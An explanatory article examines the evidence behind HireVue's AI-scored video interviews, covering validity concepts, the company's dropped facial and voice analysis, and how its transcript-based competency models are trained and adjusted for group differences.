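# HireVue's AI-scored video interviews and the evidence for them

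## What HireVue claims and how a hiring test is checked

HireVue is an American company that sells hiring software. Its best-known product records job applicants on video as they answer set questions without a live interviewer. Employers can add automatic scoring, in which a machine-learning model (a program that has learned statistical patterns from past examples) grades the answers. Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology, the branch of psychology that studies work, covers how to build hiring tests and how to check whether grades like these are related to job performance.

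HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a typical assessment, in which the applicant answers four to six interview questions on a phone or computer and plays two or three short games that test things like numerical reasoning or conscientiousness. The assessment takes 15 to 25 minutes. Each interview question targets one competency, a work-related ability or habit such as adaptability or teamwork. *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a company white paper by Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), gives the example of measuring dependability by asking about a time when other priorities made it hard to keep a commitment.

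The recruiter then sees a result for each competency and an overall result that compares the applicant with everyone else who took the assessment for that position. HireVue advises employers to show a tier, such as top, middle or bottom, and hide the number. Applicants may refuse AI scoring, in which case a recruiter rates their recorded answers. The company says that employers make the decisions. But HireVue also said, in an older, undated statement, that the top scorers move on to interviews with people, so a score near the bottom may be enough to eliminate an applicant.

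Many people who have "done a HireVue" never got a machine score. According to the same undated statement, the video platform only hosts interviews, and AI scoring is an optional extra that some customers buy. The company's published totals don't separate scored interviews from hosted ones. In the 2025 statement, HireVue reports more than 40 million video interviews and over 1,100 customers. In June 2026 the company, which now spells its name Hirevue, claimed 80 million interviews and more than 1,150 customers (Hirevue, 2026), while its "about" page, *We put the human back into human resources*, gives 80 million in one place and "70M+" in another. The apparent doubling may owe more to loose counting than to growth. The June 2026 announcement also introduced a voice program that holds a two-way conversation with the applicant. Evidence about recorded answers to set questions does not automatically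 apply to this different product.

The white paper's four authors were all HireVue employees when they wrote it, so it is best read as a vendor's account of its own product. Two of them, Nathan Mondragon and Lindsey Zuloaga, have publicly represented HireVue's science. In October 2021 Mondragon was chief I-O psychologist and Zuloaga, who has a doctorate in applied physics, was chief data scientist. Zuloaga had been director of data science in 2020, according to a speaker profile, ITIF's *Lindsey Zuloaga*. HireVue's current leadership page names Mike Hudy as chief science officer and does not list her, but it covers only senior executives, so she may still work there. Mondragon has left, and in January 2026 ProboTalent, another hiring-software firm, announced him as its president and chief strategy officer.

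### The argument from structured interviews

HireVue has made its central claim in two strengths. In the undated statement it described a score for "likelihood of success in a job role", expressly not a forecast of the hiring manager's opinion, and claimed to predict performance more accurately than human evaluators do. In the 2025 statement it describes models that "mimic trained expert human rater judgements". That is a more modest promise, since a model could mimic the raters perfectly and share all their mistakes. To get from there to performance at work takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

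1. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and raters use a fixed scale, predict job performance.
2. Human interviewers are inconsistent, and their inconsistency spoils part of the prediction.
3. A model applies one rule to every answer.
4. So a model that scores structured interviews should keep their predictive power and lose the inconsistency.

The claim about structured interviews has good support, though a reanalysis published a year after HireVue's 2021 white paper found that support weaker than earlier research had suggested. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 results from 86,311 people and found that an interview's predictive power depends on its content, how the interviewer conducts it, and the outcome being predicted. Leutner and colleagues also relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt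 and Hunter, which put the correlation between structured interviews and job performance at .51. (A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together; 0 means no linear relation.) In the reanalysis, *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that hiring tests in general predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. They lowered the figure for structured interviews to .42, which was still the highest average of any method on their list and far above the .19 for unstructured interviews. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress how much the results vary around that average. They estimate that the correlation for structured interviews would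 fall below .18 in about one setting in ten.

HireVue points out that interviewers differ from one another and that the same interviewer may differ from morning to afternoon, so an applicant can be lucky or unlucky. The company calls this "noise" or "unconscious bias", as though they were the same. Averaging enough ratings largely cancels out noise, which is random variation, but it doesn't remove bias that many raters share. A model trained on thousands of human ratings can therefore reproduce the raters' shared bias even if it filters out the noise. HireVue concedes in its undated statement that models can inherit human bias from their data, and gives this as its reason for testing them for group differences.

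Scoring every applicant by the same rule does not by itself make a test useful. A program that graded answers by word count would treat all applicants alike, but its scores would be a poor basis for hiring. The claim that the model's score carries the same information as a good interviewer's rating needs new evidence, because the research on structured interviews concerns ratings that people gave. That research supports the model's score only to the extent that the score tracks whatever was useful in those ratings. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues responded to readers who had asked how newer tools, such as recorded video interviews, compare with traditional methods. They said they were eager to know and hoped that a body of validity evidence would soon accumulate.

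### Reliability and the kinds of validity

I-O psychologists have a separate name for each thing one might check about a hiring test. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose 200 people apply for customer support jobs at a phone company. Each records answers to two questions, one on adaptability and one on teamwork. The model scores the answers, and trained raters grade the same recordings. A year later, supervisors rate the job performance of those who were hired.

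To correlate the model's adaptability scores with the raters' grades, a researcher first works out how many standard deviations each applicant's score and grade are above or below the group average. The researcher then multiplies each applicant's two numbers together and averages the 200 products. Applicants who are above average on both or below average on both raise the result towards 1, while those who are above on one and below on the other lower it.

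If the same 200 people took the interview again two weeks later, the correlation between their first and second scores would measure test-retest reliability. This differs from the consistency that HireVue advertises. A model may give the same recording the same score every time, yet give an applicant quite a different score if they tell a different story on another day. The risk is real when each competency is typically measured with one question, as Leutner and colleagues describe. Low reliability also limits how strongly scores can correlate with any outcome. In standard test theory, the maximum correlation is the square root of the score's reliability, so a retest correlation of .49 would cap it at .70.

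Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing. In this case, it is the correlation between the model's adaptability scores and the raters' adaptability grades. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the two measures are more independent. Leutner and colleagues note that similar methods produce higher correlations simply because they are similar. The raters graded the same recordings that the model scored, so the two measures are far from independent. Agreement with a colleague's account of how the applicant coped with change at work would be harder to get and would be stronger evidence.

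Discriminant validity is the opposite check: whether scores for different competencies measure different things. If the phone company's 200 adaptability scores correlate at .95 with the teamwork scores, the two sets are in effect measuring the same thing. Perhaps both reflect fluency or length of answer. Convergent validity would not reveal this, because human raters may also give fluent people higher marks on everything.

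Employers mainly care about criterion-related validity, the correlation between test scores and an outcome at work such as supervisors' ratings or sales. Agreement with raters does not establish it. Suppose the model's scores correlate with the raters' grades at .70, and those grades correlate with later performance at .42. If the model reproduces the grades without the raters' random error, it will predict performance better than the raters do, at .42 divided by .70, or .60. If it differs from the raters only through errors of its own, it will predict performance at .42 times .70, or about .29. HireVue's argument depends on something close to the first case, but agreement is .70 in both, so only data on performance can show which is true.

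Incremental validity is the predictive accuracy that a signal adds to what the other signals already give. If the phone company already used a reasoning game that correlated with performance at .30, and the best combination of game and interview reached .40, the interview would add predictive accuracy. If the combination stayed at .30, the interview would add nothing, even if it correlated well with performance on its own.

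### Following applicants or testing staff

Researchers can collect performance data in two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants, wait, and compare the scores with the new employees' job performance. This comes closest to the real use of the test, but nobody has performance ratings for the people the company turned away. If the phone company hires the 40 top scorers among its 200 applicants, their scores will lie close together, and a correlation of .42 across all 200 would shrink to about .21 among the 40 (assuming that scores and performance follow a normal distribution). Psychologists call this range restriction and have formulas to correct for it.

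A concurrent study tests current employees and compares their scores with performance ratings from the same period. It is quicker, and range restriction is usually slight because the company did not use the test to hire these employees. But they already know the work, their jobs do not depend on their answers, and the worst performers may have left.

The distinction between predictive and concurrent studies explains much of the fall in the published estimates. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier reviewers had taken their corrections for range restriction from predictive studies and applied them to all studies, although about 80% were concurrent and needed little correction. A vendor's validity figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind of study produced it and whether it has been corrected upwards.

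### What a correlation is worth

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that is associated with the score, and this share tends to look small. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on more than 30,000 people, and a trade-press report, Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), emphasized the finding that job interviews explain only 9% of the variance in performance. That 9% is equivalent to a correlation of .30, which is easier to interpret by counting people.

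Suppose that scores and performance each follow a bell curve and that the relation between them is linear (in technical terms, that they are jointly normal). Then the share of top-half scorers who are also top-half performers is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, measure both in standard deviations from the average, and write performance as r times the score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal quantity, which stands for everything the test misses. Plot each applicant with the score on the horizontal axis and that independent quantity on the vertical. The cloud of points is round, so any wedge drawn from the centre holds a share of the applicants in proportion to its angle. Top-half scorers fill the right-hand half, an angle of π. Those among them who are also top-half performers fill a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the wedge by the half gives the formula.

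The share is 50% at r = 0, about 60% at .30, and 64% at .42. It is about 66% at .49, the highest correlation with an outcome that Leutner and colleagues report for HireVue's interviews. At that correlation, 66 of the 100 applicants in the top half of the phone company's pool by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50 by chance. That is a useful gain for an employer who hires thousands of people a year. However, 34 of the 100 applicants in the bottom half by score would have performed better than the typical applicant.

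Hirevue states on its current science page, *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, that among graduate and early-career hires, high scorers are more than three times as likely to receive high performance ratings. It defines neither "high" nor the comparison group, so readers can't calculate a validity from this claim. If "high" means the top half on both measures and the comparison is with the bottom half, a threefold difference means that 75% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers receive high ratings, which would take a correlation of about .71. If "high" means the top fifth on both measures and the comparison is with the bottom fifth of scorers, a correlation of .30 is enough to give 33% against 10%.

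## Scoring face, voice and words, and the end of facial analysis

HireVue began selling AI scoring in 2014. By October 2019, more than 100 employers had used it on over a million applicants, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald. At that time, the models scored applicants' faces and voices as well as their words. Many were custom models, which HireVue trained to predict a specific outcome for one employer, such as sales or staff turnover.

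### From recordings to a ranking

To build a custom model, HireVue first needed recordings of people whose performance the employer already knew. Loren Larsen, then the company's chief technology officer, told the Post that current employees took the interview, from the weakest performers to the strongest. HireVue matched their answers with a benchmark of success, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they resolved customers' calls.

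Software then turned each recording into numbers. Mondragon told the Post that a 30-minute assessment with half a dozen questions could yield up to 500,000 data points. *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments* (Leutner and Aichholzer, 2020), a book chapter that HireVue hosts on its website, describes how these became more than 6,000 features, the measurements a model can use. A program transcribed the answers, with errors amounting to 17–24% of the words spoken. Other programs counted how often each word occurred and sorted words into categories, such as overstatement or words about thinking. The voice features included variation in tone and the length of the gaps between words. Software also tracked facial movements, such as a raised brow or a wrinkled nose, following a standard catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System. The tracking produced more than 250 variables.

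Next, HireVue's data scientists looked for the combination of features that best predicted the outcome. They tried several standard methods, the simplest being linear regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score. With thousands of features and few employees, some of the weights will reflect chance. Five of the seven employer-specific models that Leutner and Aichholzer list had samples of only 308 to 710 people. Suppose a company tests 13,335 features (the total in another of their examples) against the performance of 400 employees, and no feature is actually related to performance. About 670 features will still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. HireVue guarded against this with cross-validation, fitting the model on some of the people and testing it on the rest. This works fully only if nobody uses the held-out people to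 choose the features or the method.

HireVue then compared the model's pass rates by sex, age and ethnicity. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a model failed this check, the company removed the features responsible and retrained it. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) reconstructs the process from patents and company documents. It repeats HireVue's example of a technical support job in which the top performers tended to speak slowly. Slow speech is also more common in men, so the feature had to be removed. In an example from Leutner and Aichholzer, vocal variation accounted for 1% of a model's predictive effect but 20% of its bias.

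Removing features does not correct errors in the performance data, such as supervisors' unfairly low ratings of older employees. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues add that data on current employees leaves out everyone the employer rejected, so it can't show how many good applicants a model would wrongly turn away.

Finally, the model scored new applicants and sorted them into tiers. Roughly, applicants scored well if they talked, sounded and looked like the employees who had done well.

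HireVue claimed that its models predicted success in the job, not the hiring manager's opinion. Whether that was true of a particular model depended on its training target, the outcome it learned to predict. Leutner and Aichholzer include recruitment decisions among the possible targets, and two of their seven employer-specific models predicted hiring outcomes or job offers. Models trained on such decisions learn the opinions of the people who made them.

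### How much the face counted

Mondragon told the Post that facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score. *In re HireVue*, by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), put the share at 10% to 30% and attributed the figure to HireVue. But HireVue said in its undated statement, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre hosts, that facial expressions were "a very small percentage" of the characteristics its model reviewed.

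All three accounts can be true, because the face's share of the features can differ from its share of the score. About 250 of the 6,000 features are facial variables, which is roughly 4%, but they can still account for 29% of the weight.

Neither percentage shows the face's incremental validity, meaning how much it improves prediction beyond the words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the phone company a score based on applicants' words correlates with job performance at .40 and a score based on their faces at .32. The two scores correlate with each other at .80, because people who talk with enthusiasm also tend to smile. The face score's .32 equals .40 × .80, the correlation expected if the face were related to performance only through its overlap with the words. The best weight for the face when the two scores are combined is therefore zero, even though the face score predicts performance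 by itself.

Suppose the model gives 71% of the weight to words and 29% to the face anyway. (This can happen with ridge regression, one of the methods HireVue tried, which spreads weight across overlapping features.) With both scores measured in standard deviations, the combined score correlates with performance at

(.71 × .40 + .29 × .32) / √(.71² + .29² + 2 × .71 × .29 × .80) ≈ .39

That is slightly worse than the .40 from words alone, even though the face has 29% of the weight.

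The weight on facial scores would matter a great deal for some applicants. An applicant who scored one standard deviation above average on words would beat 84% of the pool if only words counted. If the same applicant had partial facial paralysis and scored two standard deviations below average on the face, the combined score would beat only about 55% of the pool, and the employer would gain no accuracy.

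Leutner and Aichholzer use HireVue's own data to compare two versions of one of its models, but they don't name the outcome the model predicted. The version that used only words made predictions that correlated with that outcome at .5632. Adding voice and face raised the correlation to .5644, which increased the share of variance explained from 31.7% to 31.9%.

### The objections and HireVue's replies

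The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett had recently led a review of more than a thousand papers on whether faces show universal expressions of emotion and how well algorithms can read them. According to the Press Herald version of the Post's report, her team found that software had become good at detecting facial movements but remained poor at working out what they mean. People also express emotion differently across cultures and social settings. Barrett gave the example of a scowling applicant, whom a computer might take for someone who angers easily, though people also scowl when they are concentrating, are confused or have gas.

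Larsen told the Post that most AI researchers had a limited understanding of the psychology of work, and that HireVue had trained its algorithms on the most diverse set of facial movements available. Diverse examples can help software detect a scowl on different faces, but they don't establish what the scowl means. Mondragon and Larsen both turned the criticism on human interviewers. "Humans are inconsistent by nature," Mondragon said, whereas AI could do the interviewer's work "without bias", though HireVue itself has admitted that models can inherit bias. Larsen called recruiters' thinking the "ultimate black box" and pointed out that when 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 will be rejected with or without AI. That doesn't show whether the model picks the right person.

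A better defence is that scowling can help predict sales if it went with lower sales among the employees in the training data, whatever the reason. A purely statistical model doesn't have to identify emotions, so evidence that scowls are an unreliable sign of anger does not directly refute this defence. But HireVue did not always keep to it. According to the Post, the system used facial movements to determine how excited someone seemed about a task, or how they would behave around angry customers.

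Much of Barrett's criticism applies even to the statistical model. If scowls have several causes, their relation to performance will depend on which cause is common in the group. Employees who sit the interview to help build a model may scowl for different reasons from applicants who need the job, so a weight learned from the employees could mislead when used to score applicants. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a later paper by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, mostly HireVue staff, warns that results may not generalize when the training setting differs much from the setting of use. Disability is a further problem because some conditions change how a face moves. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found no disability groups in the examples and bias tests available to them.

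In October 2019, in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, the linguist Mark Liberman called HireVue's algorithms "secret, undocumented, and unverified" and concluded that they probably had no predictive value at all. That doesn't follow, because a secret test may work, though outsiders have no good reason to believe that it does. Liberman had found no sign on HireVue's website that the models were trained on job performance, and guessed that they imitated human ratings. He was right about most of the ready-made assessments in Leutner and Aichholzer's chapter, which used human ratings of the recordings as their benchmark, but HireVue did train custom models on performance data.

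EPIC made a similar argument in November 2019, when it asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) argued that the company had not ensured the accuracy, reliability or validity of its assessments. EPIC also called the results "biased, unprovable and not replicable", as quoted in The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). HireVue did not respond to the Post's request for comment. "Unprovable" is too strong, since an employer with sales records can test whether the scores predict sales. But outsiders could not repeat such a test without the model and the data. HireVue had declined to open the system to an independent audit, although Larsen said it was exploring one.

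Liberman's and EPIC's demand for evidence applies fully to the purely statistical model. Such a model is not based on any theory of why a raised brow should matter at work, so only its predictive record can justify it. EPIC also complained that training on top performers can perpetuate past bias, and that complaint applies to this model too.

Some later evidence on the combined system came from *The potential of game- and video-based assessments for social attributes*, a study by Leutner, Sonia-Cristina and colleagues that HireVue funded and Mondragon co-wrote. The researchers recorded 718 paid volunteers answering six questions. A model used their words, voices and faces to predict how conscientious they had rated themselves in a questionnaire. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire at only .21. Among the 498 volunteers who had jobs, the scores correlated with self-rated job performance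 at .15, compared with .53 for the questionnaire. The questionnaire had an advantage because people tend to rate themselves consistently. Even so, .15 is weak support for scoring applicants, and supervisors' ratings or sales records would have made a better test.

### Dropping the face, then the voice

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, a human-resources association. In April and May, the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The audit focused on fairness and bias (ORCAA, 2021), so it offers no evidence on whether facial analysis had predicted anything.

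HireVue announced the change on 12 January 2021, as EPIC (2021) noted that day. It said it had removed visual analysis from all of its "new assessments" early in 2020. *Industry leadership*, a HireVue blog post, uses the phrase "new assessment models" instead. Neither phrase covers models that customers were already using, so some of those may have kept scoring faces for a time.

The company's scientific explanation was that software had become so much better at analysing language that visual analysis no longer added significant value. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports Zuloaga's figures, which put the contribution of nonverbal data at about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and about 4% in jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kahn does not define "predictive power". If it means variance explained, and the full model correlates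 with performance at .40, dropping the nonverbal data would lower the correlation to .3995 in most cases and to .392 in the customer-facing jobs. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their face does often "align closely", and that kind of overlap makes a second signal redundant.

These figures fit the tiny gain that Leutner and Aichholzer report, but that gain also casts doubt on HireVue's explanation. The word features in their chapter were mostly simple counts and dictionary categories, and one of the classification systems dates from 1966, yet voice and face still added almost nothing. For that model at least, the face was redundant even without recent advances in language software.

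Public concern played a part too. "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern," HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). Liff and colleagues later explained that they used only text partly because earlier studies had found that nonverbal behaviour can widen differences between groups and that some models using facial images work less well on darker skin. Applicants may also dislike having their faces scored.

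HireVue kept scoring voice after it stopped scoring faces. Wired reported in January 2021 that intonation was still in use, and in February Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tonality were small factors, which the company was reviewing for bias. In a summary dated March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated that its AI tools did not assess any visual or audio aspects of the interview, including tone of voice, so voice scoring ended between February 2021 and March 2022. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, scoring now begins by transcribing the applicant's speech.

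### Independent tests of face and voice

Academic researchers have since tested the same three signals without HireVue's models. In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models on mock video interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability, and how intelligent a person seems to strangers. Words predicted these best, and adding voice or facial behaviour did not improve the predictions. The researchers recommend using only words to assess cognitive ability.

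The result supports HireVue's decision most clearly for competencies close to cognitive ability, such as problem solving. It gives less support for sociability or composure, which may show more in the face and voice. Leutner and Aichholzer cite research on YouTube bloggers in which nonverbal behaviour explained 36% of the variance in viewers' impressions of extraversion. For conscientiousness, adding nonverbal behaviour to words raised the correlation only from .19 to .23. But these were impressions, and they warn that such ratings may reflect age, attractiveness or gender.

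*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difficulty with models that used face, voice and words. Across 1,073 mock interviews, there was more evidence of reliability and validity for models trained to predict interviewers' ratings of personality than for models trained to predict people's ratings of themselves, for which there was little. People also misjudge themselves, so this doesn't prove that the interviewers were wrong, but it leaves open the possibility that a face helps a model reproduce an observer's impression without revealing much about the applicant.

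Both studies used mock interviews, and neither tested the models against job performance. They don't show whether smiling predicts success at a hotel reception desk, the kind of job where facial analysis was most likely to be useful. The most direct evidence for such jobs is still Zuloaga's 4%, a company figure from a press interview.

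## Training a model to score interview transcripts

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes interviews scored by competency models, each of which the company supplies to many employers. HireVue trains each model to reproduce the ratings that people gave for one competency after watching recorded answers. Its earlier custom models learned from sales figures or staff turnover, but the competency models are not trained on job performance. The most detailed account of the competency models, by Liff and colleagues, covers 15 competencies.

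### From a spoken answer to a score

Suppose an applicant to the phone company has to describe a time they adapted to a substantial change during a project. The applicant talks for a minute and 45 seconds, which is about average. They say that a shop replaced its booking system a week before the holiday rush, and that they learned the new system over a weekend and taught it to two colleagues.

Speech-recognition software from an outside company, Rev.ai, first turns the recording into text. Tone of voice and facial expression drop out at this point.

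A language model called RoBERTa then turns the text into 768 numbers. Facebook trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in a huge body of text from the words around them. As a result, it represents a word differently in different contexts, so "rush" in "the holiday rush" gets different numbers from "rush" in "don't rush". HireVue trained it further on interview transcripts. Answers with similar content tend to get similar numbers even if they share few words, but no single number stands for flexibility or any other quality a person could name.

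Finally, a regression combines these numbers into a single weighted score. In the models that Liff and colleagues describe, the regression also had an input for each of several thousand words, set to 1 if the applicant used the word and 0 otherwise. The adaptability model had 9,175 inputs, of which 8,407 were single words, and only 2,829 rated answers to learn from. With more inputs than answers, an ordinary regression can usually find weights that fit every rating perfectly, including the raters' slips, and such weights would work badly for new applicants. Ridge regression guards against this by putting a price on large weights. It looks for the weights that minimize

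(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where an error is the gap between a rating and the model's score. HireVue set λ at 1,000 for all 15 models. An input then gets a large weight only if it reduces the errors across many answers.

The model's scores are closer to the average than the human ratings are. Human ratings of adaptability averaged 3.22 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of .69. The model's scores had the same average but a standard deviation of only .38. From these figures, an answer that raters gave a 5 would typically get about 3.9 from the model, and one they gave a 1 would get about 2.4. This narrower spread does no harm if the employer only uses the scores to rank applicants.

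In the version that HireVue described in 2025, only the 768 numbers go into the regression. The company argues that this makes it harder for applicants to raise their scores by inserting the right words. Its researchers test which phrases affect the scores by deleting them from answers and measuring the change. "Handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" were important for adaptability, and HireVue takes this as a sign that the model follows the raters' scale. But anyone can say that they handle change easily, and the scale is for rating what the applicant did.

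### The people the model imitates

Psychologists at HireVue wrote a scale for each competency that describes weak, middling and strong behaviour. On the adaptability scale, a novice reacts negatively to change and needs a supervisor to make it happen, while an expert adjusts quickly to a difficult change and inspires others to embrace it.

Liff and colleagues report that HireVue hired 30 evaluators with "limited prior experience rating interviews". Each attended an introductory session of up to two hours, then a session of 1 to 1.5 hours for each competency, usually with five practice answers and feedback from experts. At least two evaluators, including a man and a woman, rated each answer, and HireVue averaged their ratings. Evaluators worked on one competency at a time, and the answers for different competencies came from different interviews, so a good impression from an applicant's first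 answer could not affect the rating of the next.

HireVue's 2025 statement refers to about 60 "expert raters". "Trained" would better describe the 30 raters in the published study, because "expert" suggests experienced interviewers or people who know the job.

The averaged ratings had a reliability of .66. Each average combined about 2.3 ratings, so by the standard formula for averaging, the ratings of two individual evaluators would correlate at only about .46. A good part of any one rating therefore depended on who gave it.

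The evaluators watched the video, but the model uses only the transcript. Suppose the evaluators gave applicants with a foreign accent 0.3 points less than others for equally good answers. If those applicants used the same words as everyone else, the model could not distinguish them, and the bias would only add noise to its training. But people who learned English later may phrase things differently, and the transcription software may make characteristic errors on their speech. The model can then match the ratings more closely by giving lower scores for those phrases and errors. Bias about appearance can enter the model in the same way if appearance is correlated with wording. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), also a HireVue paper, gives a similar example: if men receive lower ratings, the phrase "my husband"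 can become a useful predictor because it usually identifies a woman.

HireVue could measure the problem by asking a second group of evaluators to rate the same answers from transcripts alone. Another concern is that the panel had no Black evaluators, although 17% of the applicants were Black; Liff and colleagues describe 47% of the evaluators as White, 40% as Asian and 13% as Hispanic. Still, Black and White applicants received similar average ratings for most competencies. The largest ethnic gap was in safety and compliance, where Asian applicants scored .22 standard deviations below White applicants.

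### How closely the scores follow the raters

Across the 15 competencies, the models' scores correlated with the averaged human ratings at .66, ranging from .55 for team orientation to .74 for compassion. The correlation for adaptability was .65. These figures come from cross-validation, so the models were tested on answers they had not been trained on. However, the same panel of evaluators rated both the training and test answers, and the models might agree less with a different panel.

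A convergent validity of .66 is better than it may look. Given the reliability of the ratings, one more evaluator from the same panel would correlate with the averaged ratings at only about .55. Even a model that perfectly captured the evaluators' shared judgement would reach only .81, the square root of the averages' reliability (.66), because the averages contain noise. Dividing .66 by .81 suggests that the model would correlate at about .81 with the average of an unlimited number of such evaluators. This supports HireVue's claim that a model can filter out the inconsistency of individual raters, but it doesn't show that their shared judgement was right.

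Scores were also fairly stable when people took the interview again. Liff and colleagues identified applicants who had answered questions on the same competency twice, about six weeks apart on average, usually because they had applied for another job or reapplied for the same one. The test-retest correlation averaged .72. It was .74 for adaptability and only .51 for safety and compliance. At .72, about three-quarters of the applicants who scored in the top half the first time would do so again. Some of this stability may come from people repeating a rehearsed story, which is weaker evidence of reliability than getting the same score for a new one.

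HireVue's 2025 statement reports 19 competencies and an average correlation with raters of .69, both higher than before. The correlation may have improved because the company now tunes a separate version of RoBERTa for each competency. It may also have improved because HireVue, by its own account, re-scored or removed answers on which the raters differed widely. Leaving out the hardest cases tends to raise the correlation, but an employer's applicants will still include such cases.

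The size of the study is unclear too. HireVue uses 99,411 once as the number of "expert ratings" and once as the number of rated answers. Each answer received two or three ratings, so 99,411 ratings would cover only about 33,000 to 50,000 answers. The job levels in the statement's table of applicants add up to 99,361, which is consistent with 99,411 being the number of answers.

### Separate scores for overlapping competencies

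An employer who buys separate scores for adaptability, dependability and teamwork will want them to measure different things. In data from 34 organizations, Liff and colleagues found that scores for different competencies correlated at .58 on average. Communication scores overlapped most with the others, at an average of .74. The adaptability score correlated more strongly with the communication score (.72) than with the human ratings of adaptability it was supposed to reproduce (.65).

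Some overlap is natural, since an applicant who explains things badly gives the rater less evidence of anything else. But the design added to it. Evaluators rated communication at the same time as the main competency, and the communication score is an average over all the answers, including the one on adaptability. HireVue had also tuned its single version of RoBERTa to predict communication ratings, then used the resulting 768 numbers in every model. HireVue later introduced separate tuning, which could reduce this overlap, but the 2025 statement gives no new correlations between competencies.

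Scores from 13 of the 15 models agreed significantly better with human ratings of the same competency than, on average, with the other models' scores. Human interviewers often have trouble rating different qualities separately too. Liff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ratings of different qualities in one interview agreed more closely than ratings of the same quality in two interviews.

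For a recruiter, the overlap makes small differences between an applicant's scores hard to interpret. Suppose someone scores higher on adaptability than on dependability. The two scores have retest correlations of .74 and .65, and they correlate with each other at .52. If the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, the retest reliability of the gap between the scores is

((.74 + .65)/2 − .52) / (1 − .52) ≈ .36

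So the gap could easily shrink or reverse if the applicant took the interview again. The overall score is more dependable because errors in the separate scores partly cancel out.

HireVue also promotes the option of giving extra weight to one competency, such as teamwork. If five scores all correlate at .58 with one another, doubling the weight of one produces an overall score that correlates at .99 with the original, so the ranking of candidates would barely change.

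### A penalty for differences between groups

A model that copies ratings will tend to copy any group differences in them. HireVue used to deal with this mainly by removing inputs. Rottman and colleagues developed an alternative, which Liff and colleagues used for the competency models. It adds a third term to the ridge regression, so that training minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ² + β Σₖ (mₖ − m)²

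Here yᵢ is person i's rating, ŷᵢ is the model's score for them, and wⱼ is the weight of input j. α has the same role as λ above. In the new term, mₖ is the average score of group k and m is the average score of everyone. The groups are men, women, four ethnic groups, and people under and over 40. If β is zero, group differences add no penalty. As β rises, the group averages move closer together and the model loses some accuracy. Group membership is used only in training, so the model can score applicants without it.

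Rottman and colleagues tried this on interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organization. They trained on the rated performance of the 13,518 people hired, whereas the competency models are trained on interview ratings, but the trade-off works the same way. The last column below converts the gap into pass rates, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Correlation with rated performance | White–Black gap, in standard deviations | Black applicants passing when 50% of White applicants pass |
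|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (β = 0) | .556 | .617 | 27% |
| β = 0.3 | .543 | .412 | 34% |
| β = 30 | .484 | .053 | 48% |
| β = 100 | .482 | .046 | 48% |
| 4,000 inputs removed, no penalty | .418 | .073 | 47% |

Raising β from 0 to 100 almost eliminates the gap but lowers the correlation from .556 to .482. At the lower correlation, about 66 of every 100 top-half scorers would be top-half performers, down from 69. Removing inputs to get a similar result lowers the correlation much more.

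Researchers outside HireVue have also had some success with the method. In *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (2025), Speer, Hickman and colleagues tested it in simulations and six real assessment settings. It predicted about as well as other scoring methods, with less risk of adverse impact. However, *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (2023) concludes that machine learning in general is unlikely to resolve adverse impact but may bring incremental improvements.

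Choosing β requires judgement. At HireVue, two psychologists looked at the trade-off for each competency and chose values from 0.1 for dependability to 7 for communication. In the finished models, the gap between Asian and White applicants' scores for safety and compliance was .04, compared with .22 in the human ratings.

The penalty for score differences between groups pulls their averages together, whatever the reason they differ. If the human raters were biased, some of the drop in the model's agreement with them comes from removing that bias. But the penalty also hides part of any real difference in the quality of the groups' answers. It doesn't directly protect groups left out of the formula, such as people with a speech impairment or a regional accent.

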